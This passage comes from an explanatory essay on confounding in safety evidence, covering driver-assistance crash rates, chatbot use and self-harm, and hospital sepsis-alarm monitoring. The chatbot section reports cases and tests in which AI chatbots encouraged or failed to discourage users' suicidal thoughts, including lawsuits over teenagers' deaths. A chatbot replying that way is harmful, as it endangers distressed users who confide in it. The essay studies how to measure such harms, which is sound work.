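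Koopman concluded that an earlier Tesla report, from November 2025, showed nothing useful about FSD's safety. That seems too strong for the newer figures. A 48% reduction has an E-value of about 3.3, meaning that a single hidden common cause could fully explain it only if its risk ratios with both FSD use and crashes were about that large, which is demanding. Several weaker causes could also explain it together, but a critic now has to assume much more than that FSD is used on easier miles.

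Tesla's rule for assigning crashes to a driving mode may be a bigger weakness. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rules use 30 seconds. FSD had 382 major collisions in these data, against 12,668 in manual driving. If 100 of the manual collisions happened 5 to 30 seconds after a driver took over from FSD, moving them to FSD would raise its rate by 26% and cut its adjusted advantage from 48% to about 34%. But a longer window would also count crashes against FSD when the driver had routinely taken over to park.

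A useful negative control would be crashes in which another car hits a Tesla that has been waiting at a red light for several seconds, since FSD can hardly cause or prevent them. If these crashes were also about half as common per mile with FSD on, the two modes would probably differ in where, when or for how long cars stop in traffic. Tesla could learn even more by giving free FSD subscriptions to randomly chosen owners and comparing all their crashes, in either mode, with those of owners who did not get one. That comparison would not depend on when drivers switch FSD on or on the five-second rule.

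Tesla's most dramatic claims compare FSD with the average US vehicle. Koopman notes that on highways, FSD goes about 8.9 million miles between major collisions, compared with 1.5 million for the average vehicle and 5 million for a manually driven Tesla with active safety. FSD thus appears 5.9 times better than the average vehicle and 1.8 times better than the manually driven Tesla. Much of the difference presumably comes from the cars, since the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks many modern safety features.

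The highway figure for the average vehicle is more an estimate than an observation of highway driving. Tesla's FSD safety page says the company divides national mileage by an estimate of the vehicles involved in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. This doesn't give comparable rates for highways and other roads, so Tesla applies the proportions from its own manually driven cars. The benchmark also includes towed cars whose airbags did not deploy, which Tesla excludes from its own count.

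### Counting crashes by brand

Most carmakers don't publish crash rates for their driver-assistance systems, so people who want to compare brands often turn to NHTSA's crash reports. Since 2021 the agency has required manufacturers to report certain crashes. Under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a crash involving a Level 2 system qualifies if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

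These reports are useful for finding defects but poor for ranking brands. A maker only has to report crashes it learns about. Some makers get crash data from their cars almost immediately, while others may hear of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA warns that a maker with better data transmission may report more crashes for this reason alone. Makers also don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they have on the road or how far people drive them.

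Suppose two brands have equally safe systems that crash once per million miles. Customers of the first drive 2 billion miles with the system on, and its maker learns of 90% of the crashes. Customers of the second drive 1 billion miles, and its maker learns of 30%. NHTSA would receive 1,800 reports from the first and 300 from the second. Dividing by miles would reduce the ratio between the brands from 6 to 3, even though their crash rates are equal. The remaining difference comes from biased recording, which adjusting for road type or driver age would not fix.

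Good data transmission doesn't guarantee a complete count either. Koopman says he knows of several fatal crashes with damage so severe that Tesla said it never received data. The order partly makes up for this by requiring makers to also report crashes they learn of from lawsuits, the press or customers.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the reporting rules from June 16, 2025. Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes. They report less serious crashes monthly, and only if the vehicle had an automated driving system (Level 3 and above), which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions. These monthly reports generally cover crashes with more than $1,000 of damage. A vehicle needing a tow is enough on its own to require a five-day report only if the crash involved an automated driving system. When several companies are responsible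 for the same vehicle or its equipment, usually only one now has to report.

Any change in the number of reports around June 2025 may therefore reflect the new rules rather than a change in how safe the cars are. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) objected that the amendment did not meaningfully address underreporting by companies. The amendment also left out the number of miles driven with each system on, the figure that would help most in comparing brands.

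### Waymo and the human benchmark

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver to choose when the system is on, which removes one source of confounding. But the company decides where and when the cars operate, so a comparison with human drivers still has to match the places and roads.

Early studies show how difficult it was to compare automated and human-driven cars on equal terms. Goodall describes a 2016 comparison that used crash rates from the California Highway Patrol, which covers state and interstate roads, although Waymo was testing mostly on local streets. A 2017 study compared Waymo crashes that were serious enough to report to the police with human crashes that someone had actually reported. In 2021 Goodall found that other vehicles hit automated cars from behind five times as often as they hit human-driven ones. Much of that difference came from the automated cars' heavier use of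 city streets, so road type made automation look worse.

Waymo's researchers have since made more closely matched comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares driverless trips with human driving in the same cities. It excludes freeways from the human benchmark and compares crashes of similar severity. Koopman, who is highly critical of Tesla's method, calls Waymo's benchmark much more nuanced. In November 2025 he cited Waymo's claim of 79% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers.

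A fair benchmark also has to allow for human crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported. Correcting for this multiplies the human injury crash rate by 1.47 (1 / 0.68) and the property-damage crash rate by 2.5. Older estimates that Goodall cites were 15% and 24%, which would give factors of 1.18 and 1.32. Comparisons of minor crashes therefore depend heavily on which estimate the analyst uses.

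This correction affects the result for airbag crashes much less. Even if the human airbag benchmark were too high by the full factor of 1.47, Waymo's 79% advantage would fall only to 69%.

Critics can fairly object that Waymo employees wrote the comparison using the company's own mileage figures. Peer review offers some protection, though reviewers seldom check raw records. Outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts against the reports it must send to NHTSA, and its California test mileage against the figures it must give the state. They cannot as easily check exactly where and when the cars drove, which matters because crash risk can vary a lot between streets in the same city.

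Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Tesla's data give a rough idea of how much the car might matter. Away from highways, its early models without active safety features crash about 2.1 times as often as its newer ones. If every car in Waymo's benchmark were like those early models, and the cars alone caused the 2.1-fold difference, robotaxis would still have about 56% fewer airbag crashes than people in newer cars.

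How strict the benchmark should be depends on the decision. A city that expects robotaxis to replace ordinary trips would want to compare them with the drivers and cars now making those trips. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and driving their own new car sober would want a stricter comparison, with sober drivers in new cars.

### Studies that include only crashes

Researchers without mileage data sometimes compare one set of crashes with another. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents*, matched crashes of vehicles with driving automation to crashes of human-driven ones in similar circumstances. They concluded that automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely when turning.

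Every vehicle in the study had crashed, so the study cannot establish how likely any of them was to crash. Suppose the crash risk per mile is the same for automated and human-driven cars and does not vary by hour, but automated cars drive 20% of their miles at dawn or dusk and human-driven cars only 5%. Then 20% of automated cars' crashes and 5% of human-driven cars' crashes will happen at dawn or dusk. The odds that a crash happened at those times are 0.20 / 0.80 for automated cars and 0.05 / 0.95 for human-driven ones, an odds ratio of 4.75. That is close to the published 5.25, although automation has no effect on crash risk in this example.

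Matching crashes by weather or road type can show how the crashes of automated cars differ from those of other cars, for example whether they tend to be less severe. Crash rates still can't be estimated this way, because the data leave out trips without a crash.

Traffic researchers sometimes estimate exposure from crash data alone by counting the vehicles that at-fault drivers hit. These vehicles should be a rough sample of the traffic at the time. But the method assumes that all vehicles are equally likely to be hit, and Goodall's study of rear-end crashes casts doubt on that for automated cars. If other drivers hit automated cars more often because of the way the cars brake, the method would overestimate how much these cars are driven and make them look safer than they are.

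## Chatbots and self-harm: distress that precedes use

People in distress may talk to chatbots more than others do, and they are also more likely to harm themselves, so heavy use could look dangerous even if it had no effect. Driver assistance has the opposite problem, because drivers mostly turn it on where driving is easy, which makes it look safer than it is.

Surveys find that heavy users have worse mental health. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. Of those who used AI at least daily, 32% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 26% of the rest. After adjusting for demographic factors such as age and income, daily users had 29% higher odds of such symptoms. Adjusting for social media use made no difference. Personal use was associated with worse symptoms, but use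 for work or school was not.

Perlis and colleagues write that their results fit depression leading to AI use just as well as AI use leading to depression, and that earlier psychiatric illness could be a confounder. The 29% higher odds they found correspond to a risk about 1.2 times as high. By Ding and VanderWeele's bound, a history of depression that made current symptoms four times as likely could explain the whole gap if it were only 1.3 times as common among daily users as among other people.

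### Three structures behind one correlation

Epidemiologists call a closely related problem *confounding by indication*, where the indication is a doctor's reason for prescribing a drug. People who take antidepressants are more depressed on average than people who don't, because depression is why they take them, so a naive comparison would make the drugs look like the cause. Similarly, loneliness or despair can lead someone to open ChatGPT. The chatbot case is harder in one respect, because a prescription usually comes with a diagnosis on file, while usage statistics record how long someone talked but not why.

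At least three causal structures would produce a correlation between chatbot use and self-harm. Distress may cause both, with use having no effect on self-harm. Use may cause or deepen distress, for example by taking time away from friends, and that distress may lead to self-harm, which would make distress a mediator. Or use and distress may increase each other, as when a lonely person talks to a chatbot, sees friends less and becomes lonelier.

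The first structure can produce a large false effect. Suppose 10,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 users are in distress, and 40% of the distressed users and 10% of the others use it heavily. In a year, 2% of distressed users and 0.1% of the others harm themselves, regardless of how much they use it. Heavy users would then be about three times as likely to harm themselves as light users (0.68% against 0.23%). Even if the chatbot prevented a quarter of the self-harm among distressed heavy users, heavy users would still be 2.3 times as likely to harm themselves.

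The relationship between chatbot use and distress is hardest to analyse when each affects the other. Distress in March is then both an effect of use in February and a cause of use in April. Adjusting for it removes part of the effect of February's use, but the effect of April's use is confounded without that adjustment. Epidemiologists have methods for this problem, but the methods require repeated measurements of both use and distress, which incident databases don't contain.

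### Counting bad replies

Mengesha and colleagues avoided the question of what causes distress by starting with users who already had thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Their monitoring exercise covers conversations in which such users in the US seek support from a chatbot. It compares how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 had the chatbot encouraging the thoughts or failing to discourage them. It counts a bad reply as the harm, whether or not the user came to any harm afterwards.

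A language model searched AIID and found 2 matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The estimated number of harms in those incidents rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Both 2024 incidents were individual suicides. Of the 2025 incidents, six involved individuals, three were safety tests in which testers elicited bad replies, and three were composite reports of a pattern across many users.

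One composite drew on a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters. The other two account for the jump. One drew on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as self-harm.

The harm count therefore rose at least 5,000-fold mainly because two documents of a different kind entered the database. The OpenAI statement is an especially poor basis for counting harms because the number of users with suicidal thoughts measures distress, the suspected common cause, rather than how the chatbot replied. Counting only individual cases gives 2 and 6. In AIM, matches rose from 8 to 77, but one case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed composites and duplicates. Numbers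 this small are weak evidence of a trend, particularly when lawsuits were drawing press attention to the subject.

For their main estimate, Mengesha and colleagues instead started with the number of Americans using chatbots each week, which they estimated grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied each month's figure by 0.15%, the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). That gives an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

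The harm estimate uses rates of undesired replies inferred from OpenAI's published test results: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. It comes to about 2.4 million undesired replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Bad replies grew by a factor of 1.7 while conversations tripled, so bad replies per conversation fell by about 45%. With medium confidence, Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "Mitigating", meaning exposure is growing but each use is becoming less harmful. After they allowed for errors of roughly a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, "Mitigating" had a weight of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%.

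The direction is plausible, but it depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. The 0.15% figure enters both the harm and the exposure estimates, so it largely cancels out of the rate per conversation. The rate then depends mainly on the share of undesired replies in those tests. OpenAI says the tests use deliberately difficult conversations whose error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so the true number of bad replies in 2025 was probably well below 4 million.

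The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The inferred shares imply that undesired replies fell by 87% between the older GPT-4o model and the October version of GPT-5, but clinicians who compared the two models for OpenAI found a fall of only 52%. If the clinicians' figure is right, undesired replies per conversation would have fallen by roughly 20% to 30% between the two years, depending on how good the August version was. Even a perfect count of undesired replies would not show how often one leads to self-harm, or how often a good reply prevents it.

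### A share with no comparison group

OpenAI's 0.15% figure amounted to roughly a million people a week when the company published it. Many people in serious distress talk to ChatGPT, so the quality of its replies matters. But the figure does not show that ChatGPT caused their distress, because OpenAI gave no comparable figure for similar people who don't use it.

Such a figure would be hard to find. Surveys like the one by Perlis and colleagues ask about thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks, whereas OpenAI counts what people type to a chatbot in one week. A chatbot that people trusted with such thoughts, and that helped them, would also have a high share.

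The estimate is rough as well. OpenAI says its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. If the system wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the other users, and OpenAI did not correct for this, two thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. OpenAI also warns that its future figures may not be comparable with this one, so a rise next year could come from better detection.

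### What each design can rule out

| Design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One survey at a single time | Common causes that the survey measured well | Whether use or distress came first |
| Repeated surveys of the same people | Distress measured at the start as the whole explanation | Events between surveys that raise both use and distress |
| Random assignment of a chatbot's style or topic | Confounding of style or topic | Effects of the amount of use |
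| Random withdrawal of access | Confounding of access during the trial | Rare harms, and effects on people who would not take part |
| Transcript of one case | Some false accounts of what the user and chatbot wrote | What would have happened without the chatbot |

Studies that follow people over time have found evidence that chatbot use predicts loneliness and that loneliness predicts use. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Greater social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, feeling less connected to others predicted more chatbot use, but use did not predict a loss of connection. Use and loneliness could reinforce each other, or the results could reflect a difference between the two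 questionnaires. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory.

For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Use at the start predicted lower well-being only indirectly, through use at the follow-up. People who were still heavily engaged at the follow-up felt worse and spent less time with others. But the second survey measured engagement, time with others and well-being together, so it can't show which changed first. Someone who lost a partner between the surveys might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. The results also call for caution because 63% of the original sample was lost by the follow-up.

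There is some evidence that distress comes first in teenagers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

A randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI does not prove that heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants' average use ranged from 1 minute a day to nearly 28, and no group went without a chatbot.

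Participants who talked to the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. Because they chose how long to talk, this finding is observational even though it comes from a randomised trial. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but that doesn't account for distress that began during the month.

Even the comparison between voice and text is less secure than it seems, because the analysis that found voice users slightly less lonely held daily time fixed. The assigned mode affected how much time people spent, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Time is therefore a mediator, and holding it fixed can hide part of the effect of voice and bring back confounding that random assignment had removed.

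Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised how warm the chatbot was. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults had short conversations every weekday with models that ranged from cold and formal to openly seeking friendship. The warmer models left people sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship. They had no detectable effect on emotional health, and the 95% interval excludes a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

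Participants assigned to emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to politics. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that emotional talk did no harm and political talk did some good, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomise who had one conversation and who had a month of them.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closer to testing the effect of use. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and increased contact with other people, but had no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would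 otherwise have sought from AI.

This is the best evidence so far that ordinary use makes people a little lonelier, but it is not strong. The p-value is 0.03, and 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the group with the longer break. Participants also knew they were giving up AI, which may have affected how they answered.

People who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping than lighter users did. If long hours with a chatbot made heavy users lonely, they should have gained the most. This is weak evidence that loneliness leads to heavy use more than the reverse. However, 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI if paid $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

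*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness, and a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion did better than those without one. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion did.

None of these trials reports self-harm as an outcome, and they were too small to detect an effect on something so rare. A large company could run a bigger trial by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its accounts first, then comparing how often signs of suicidal planning recur in each half. That would test the safeguard rather than chatbots in general, and the company could not withhold the safeguard from the other half for long.

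### What a transcript can show

Families and clinicians can reply that they have read the conversations, so they are not inferring harm from a correlation. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company responded that Raine had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used it, and that the excerpts in the complaint needed more context. The family's lawyer called the response disturbing and said Raine had used ChatGPT as its makers had programmed it to work.

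OpenAI's point about timing applies the confounding argument to one person. It bears on whether ChatGPT started his distress, but much less on whether its replies made that distress worse. A bad reply may matter most for someone who is already suicidal.

LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which the parents say their son had no history of mental health problems. They say he used ChatGPT occasionally for homework and hobbies for nearly three years, until early 2026, when it steered him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism over three months. If their account is right, distress did not precede his use, though it could have begun for reasons outside the conversations. No court has yet tested these allegations.

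In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, clinicians similarly argue that judging a chatbot by single replies can miss the danger, because a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* gives this some support. In it, OpenAI describes work to keep safeguards reliable in long conversations and admits that filters sometimes underestimate how serious a message is.

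A chatbot may have contributed to one person's self-harm even if confounding explains the correlation across the population. Suppose that among a million distressed users, a chatbot's replies cause 50 people to harm themselves and prevent 50 others from doing so. The rate of self-harm is the same as it would be without the chatbot, so even a perfect study would find no average effect. Yet 50 families would be right to say that the chatbot contributed. Their cases would not show that chatbots raise the rate of self-harm, and a ban would harm as many people as it protected. A court deciding one family's claim therefore needs different evidence from a regulator deciding whether to restrict a product.

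A complete transcript can show what the user disclosed and when, whether the chatbot encouraged or discouraged seeking help, and which of them first raised an idea. It can't show what happened outside the conversation, or what the person would have done after a better reply or with no chatbot at all. Public transcripts are also a selected group, because families release them after a death, while conversations that helped someone in distress usually stay private.

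Collecting more accounts from people who choose to report harm does not remove the selection bias. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them, and describes the results as preliminary signals, not evidence of how common the harm is or what caused it. A survey of 3,466 US adolescents, cited in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, is a better guide to how common bad replies are, because it did not recruit people who wanted to report harm. Of those surveyed, 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This figure depends on how they remembered and interpreted the chatbot's replies, and distressed teenagers probably bring up self-harm more often.

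Researchers could learn more by comparing the transcripts of users who later harmed themselves with those of users who disclosed similar distress but did not harm themselves. If bad replies were more common in the first group, prior distress would be a less convincing explanation. Chatbot replies are also partly random, so people who write nearly the same thing sometimes get better or worse replies by chance, which is close to random assignment. Only the companies have enough conversations for such a study, and they would also need to learn what happened to users afterwards, perhaps from health records that users agreed to share.

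## Hospital risk alarms: clinicians' suspicion and treatment

Many hospitals run software that estimates each patient's risk of a complication and raises an alarm when the risk is high. Staff can check on a dashboard whether the patients with high scores were the ones who fell ill. Unlike public incident databases, hospital records cover nearly every patient, including those who stayed well, so the denominator is known. But doctors' actions affect both the scores and the outcomes, which can make a model look better or worse than it is.

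A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, orders blood tests and antibiotics. If a risk model uses those orders as inputs, the patient's score rises. The doctor's suspicion also makes a recorded diagnosis of sepsis more likely, so it is a common cause of the high score and the diagnosis. The model then seems to predict something the staff already suspected.

The second problem comes from treatment. When an alarm prompts doctors to treat a patient early and the treatment works, the dashboard shows a high score followed by no illness.

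### The University of Michigan study

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the hospital set the alarm threshold at 6.

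The researchers used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Lactate often builds up in the blood during sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. For three cutoff times, the researchers calculated the model's accuracy using each patient's highest score up to that time. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

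| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Doctors' suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole drop in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47, because the model also has less information early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the same two cutoffs, so 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop might have occurred even if it had never used orders.

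Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that the size of such a drop doesn't measure how much a model relies on clinicians' judgement, because the cutoff also changes which scores the analyst compares. Half of the Michigan sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours, whereas the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. A patient's highest score can rise but not fall during a stay. If the researchers counted longer stretches for patients without sepsis, those patients had more time to reach a high score, which could explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5.

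The model gave this hospital almost no useful warning before its doctors acted. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found a similar result in two county emergency departments in 2023, where the median warning time was 0 minutes.

Epic responded that several organisations using the model in other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). This is a reasonable point, but better outcomes don't show that the alarm detects sepsis before doctors suspect it. An alarm that only repeats a doctor's suspicion could still help if it made the rest of the team act sooner. Testing this requires comparing patients treated with and without the alarm. Kamran and colleagues cite one such study, which found that the model did not speed up antibiotics.

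### Suspicion in the inputs and in the diagnosis

Developers routinely check for *leakage*, in which a model uses information that wasn't available at the time of the prediction. Yang and colleagues point out that this check wouldn't detect the problem here. If a doctor orders a lactate test at 9:00, a model can use the order at 9:15 without leakage, but its accuracy at 9:15 is weak evidence of how accurate it would have been at 8:45.

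Staff activity can be highly informative on its own. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and records of the care team's actions. The models had no test results, vital signs or notes, but they came close to the published accuracy of models that used the full record.

Clinicians' suspicion also affects who counts as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, a patient qualifies only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected is therefore recorded as not having it, and if the model flagged that patient, the alarm counts as false. To correct this, Yang and colleagues propose that reviewers assess a sample of patients using only the records available at a given hour, without knowing what happened later.

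### The second version of the model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only to 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. For the cases the model caught, the median warning before that order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. The old version did worse at every site.

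Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham without showing the scores to clinicians, so the scores could not have affected treatment. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it didn't fall when the researchers counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because they defined Sepsis-3 onset as the time of a culture or antibiotics.

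Counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75 but raised a measure of precision from 0.24 to 0.38. Because that measure rises when sepsis is more common, the remaining patients were probably sicker on average and harder to tell apart, which would account for some of the fall in AUROC.

The new version still uses medication and procedures as inputs, so clinicians' suspicion can still influence the scores. Its measured accuracy also depends on whether the analyst evaluates patients or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUROC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score but 0.62 using every prediction. According to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than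 100 organisations still used the old one.

### How better treatment can look like a failing model

Suppose a model flags 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients each year and assigns each of them a 40% risk of deteriorating under standard care. The model is right on average, but 500 of the flagged patients are very sick, with a 60% risk, and 500 are less sick, with a 20% risk. The other 9,000 patients have a 2% risk.

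In the first year, staff ignore the alarms and everyone gets standard care. In the second, staff give early treatment to all 500 very sick patients and 300 of the less sick ones, which prevents three quarters of the deteriorations those patients would otherwise have had.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorated | 400 | 130 |
| Other patients who deteriorated | 180 | 180 |
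| Share of flagged patients who deteriorated | 40% | 13% |
| Share of deteriorations that the model had flagged | 69% | 42% |
| Share of untreated flagged patients who deteriorated | 40% | 20% |

The hospital has prevented 270 deteriorations, yet every measure of the model's accuracy has got worse. If engineers retrained the model on the second year's data, it would estimate these patients' risk at 13%. That is below the 20% alarm threshold, so the alarms would stop, and if staff relied on them, the 270 deteriorations would occur again.

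Treatment is a mediator because the alarm prevents harm by prompting it. Looking only at untreated patients avoids this effect, since the alarm did not change their outcomes, but it introduces severity as a confounder, much like confounding by indication. Doctors treated the sickest patients first, so the 200 untreated patients were all less sick. Only 20% of them deteriorated, which makes the model appear to overstate the risk by a factor of two.

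### Two assumptions that make monitoring valid

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, showed that a hospital can still monitor a model using only untreated patients if one of two assumptions holds. Under either assumption, the hospital looks for changes in how often untreated patients with a given score fall ill, rather than in overall accuracy.

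The first assumption, *conditional exchangeability*, is that treated and untreated patients with the same score have the same risk under standard care. This fails in the example because doctors can see how sick patients are and the score doesn't fully reflect it. If the hospital records severity, it can compare patients with the same score and severity. Less sick untreated patients deteriorated 20% of the time in both years, which correctly indicates that nothing had changed. But the hospital can't learn the very sick patients' risk under standard care from this comparison, because it treated them all.

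The second assumption, *time-constant selection bias*, allows doctors to act on things that nobody recorded. Untreated patients may differ from the rest, as long as the difference stays the same over time. For patients with score q, it requires that:

risk of all patients under standard care − risk of untreated patients = h(q)

The assumption allows the gap h(q) to depend on the score but not on the date. In the example, the gap was zero in the first year and 20 percentage points in the second, so the assumption fails when staff start acting on the alarms. If staff then kept to the same habits, the hospital could begin monitoring from the second year. If the risk under standard care later rose by 10 points for everyone, the rate among untreated patients would rise from 20% to 30%, and the hospital would measure the change correctly.

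If everyone's risk instead rose by a quarter, the average risk for flagged patients would go from 40% to 50%, but the rate among untreated flagged patients would go only from 20% to 25%. The hospital would see half of the true change. Difference-in-differences has the same weakness. Feng and colleagues therefore say that a hospital relying on this assumption must model changes in absolute risk.

### The cumulative-sum chart

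A hospital also needs a rule for deciding when a run of bad results is more than chance. For this, Feng and colleagues adapted the *cumulative-sum chart* (CUSUM), a method from industrial quality control.

1. The hospital collects outcomes from an initial group of untreated patients and estimates the normal risk at each score.
2. For each new untreated patient, the software subtracts the expected risk from the outcome, which is 1 if the patient fell ill and 0 otherwise. With an expected risk of 20%, a patient who falls ill contributes 0.8 and one who doesn't contributes −0.2.
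3. It adds up these differences from every possible starting date to the present and keeps the largest total, ignoring the sign:

   C(t) = max over s of |Σ (outcome − expected risk)|, summed from patient s to patient t

4. It raises an alert when C(t) exceeds a limit.

While the true risk stays at 20%, the differences tend to cancel out. If the risk rises to 30%, the total grows by an average of 0.1 per patient, or 10 after 100 patients. Because the method tries every starting date, the hospital doesn't need to know when the change began. The full version also weights each difference by the patient's score and other characteristics, so it can detect a change that affects only some patients.

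The limit has to change over time because doctors' habits change, and so does the mix of untreated patients. The software simulates many sets of outcomes for the same patients as if the model's accuracy had not changed. It sets the limit so that only a chosen share of these simulations, such as 10% over the whole period, would raise a false alert. It updates the expected risk as it goes, using only earlier patients.

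### What the simulations and the hospital data showed

In simulations, the false alert rate was close to the 10% target when the initial group of patients was large enough, but exceeded it when the group was small. Doctors' trust in the model mattered most when its accuracy fell mainly for high-risk patients. If doctors trusted the model enough to treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, the patients with the largest change, for whom errors could matter most, dropped out of the data and the alert came much later.

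Feng and colleagues also deliberately violated the second assumption. In the worst case, doctors changed whom they treated at the same moment the model's accuracy changed, which partly hid the change in accuracy and cut the chance of detecting it by 30%. The researchers consider this timing unlikely, since doctors would have to know exactly when the model had begun to fail. But a single event, such as a new treatment protocol or an epidemic, could change both treatment decisions and the model's accuracy at once, without anyone noticing a problem with the model.

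Their case study illustrates this risk. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records from the University of California, San Francisco, and then replayed later records as if the hospital had been monitoring the model. They counted patients who got fewer than two anti-nausea drugs as untreated. The chart raised an alert in late 2020 and suggested the change had begun in May.

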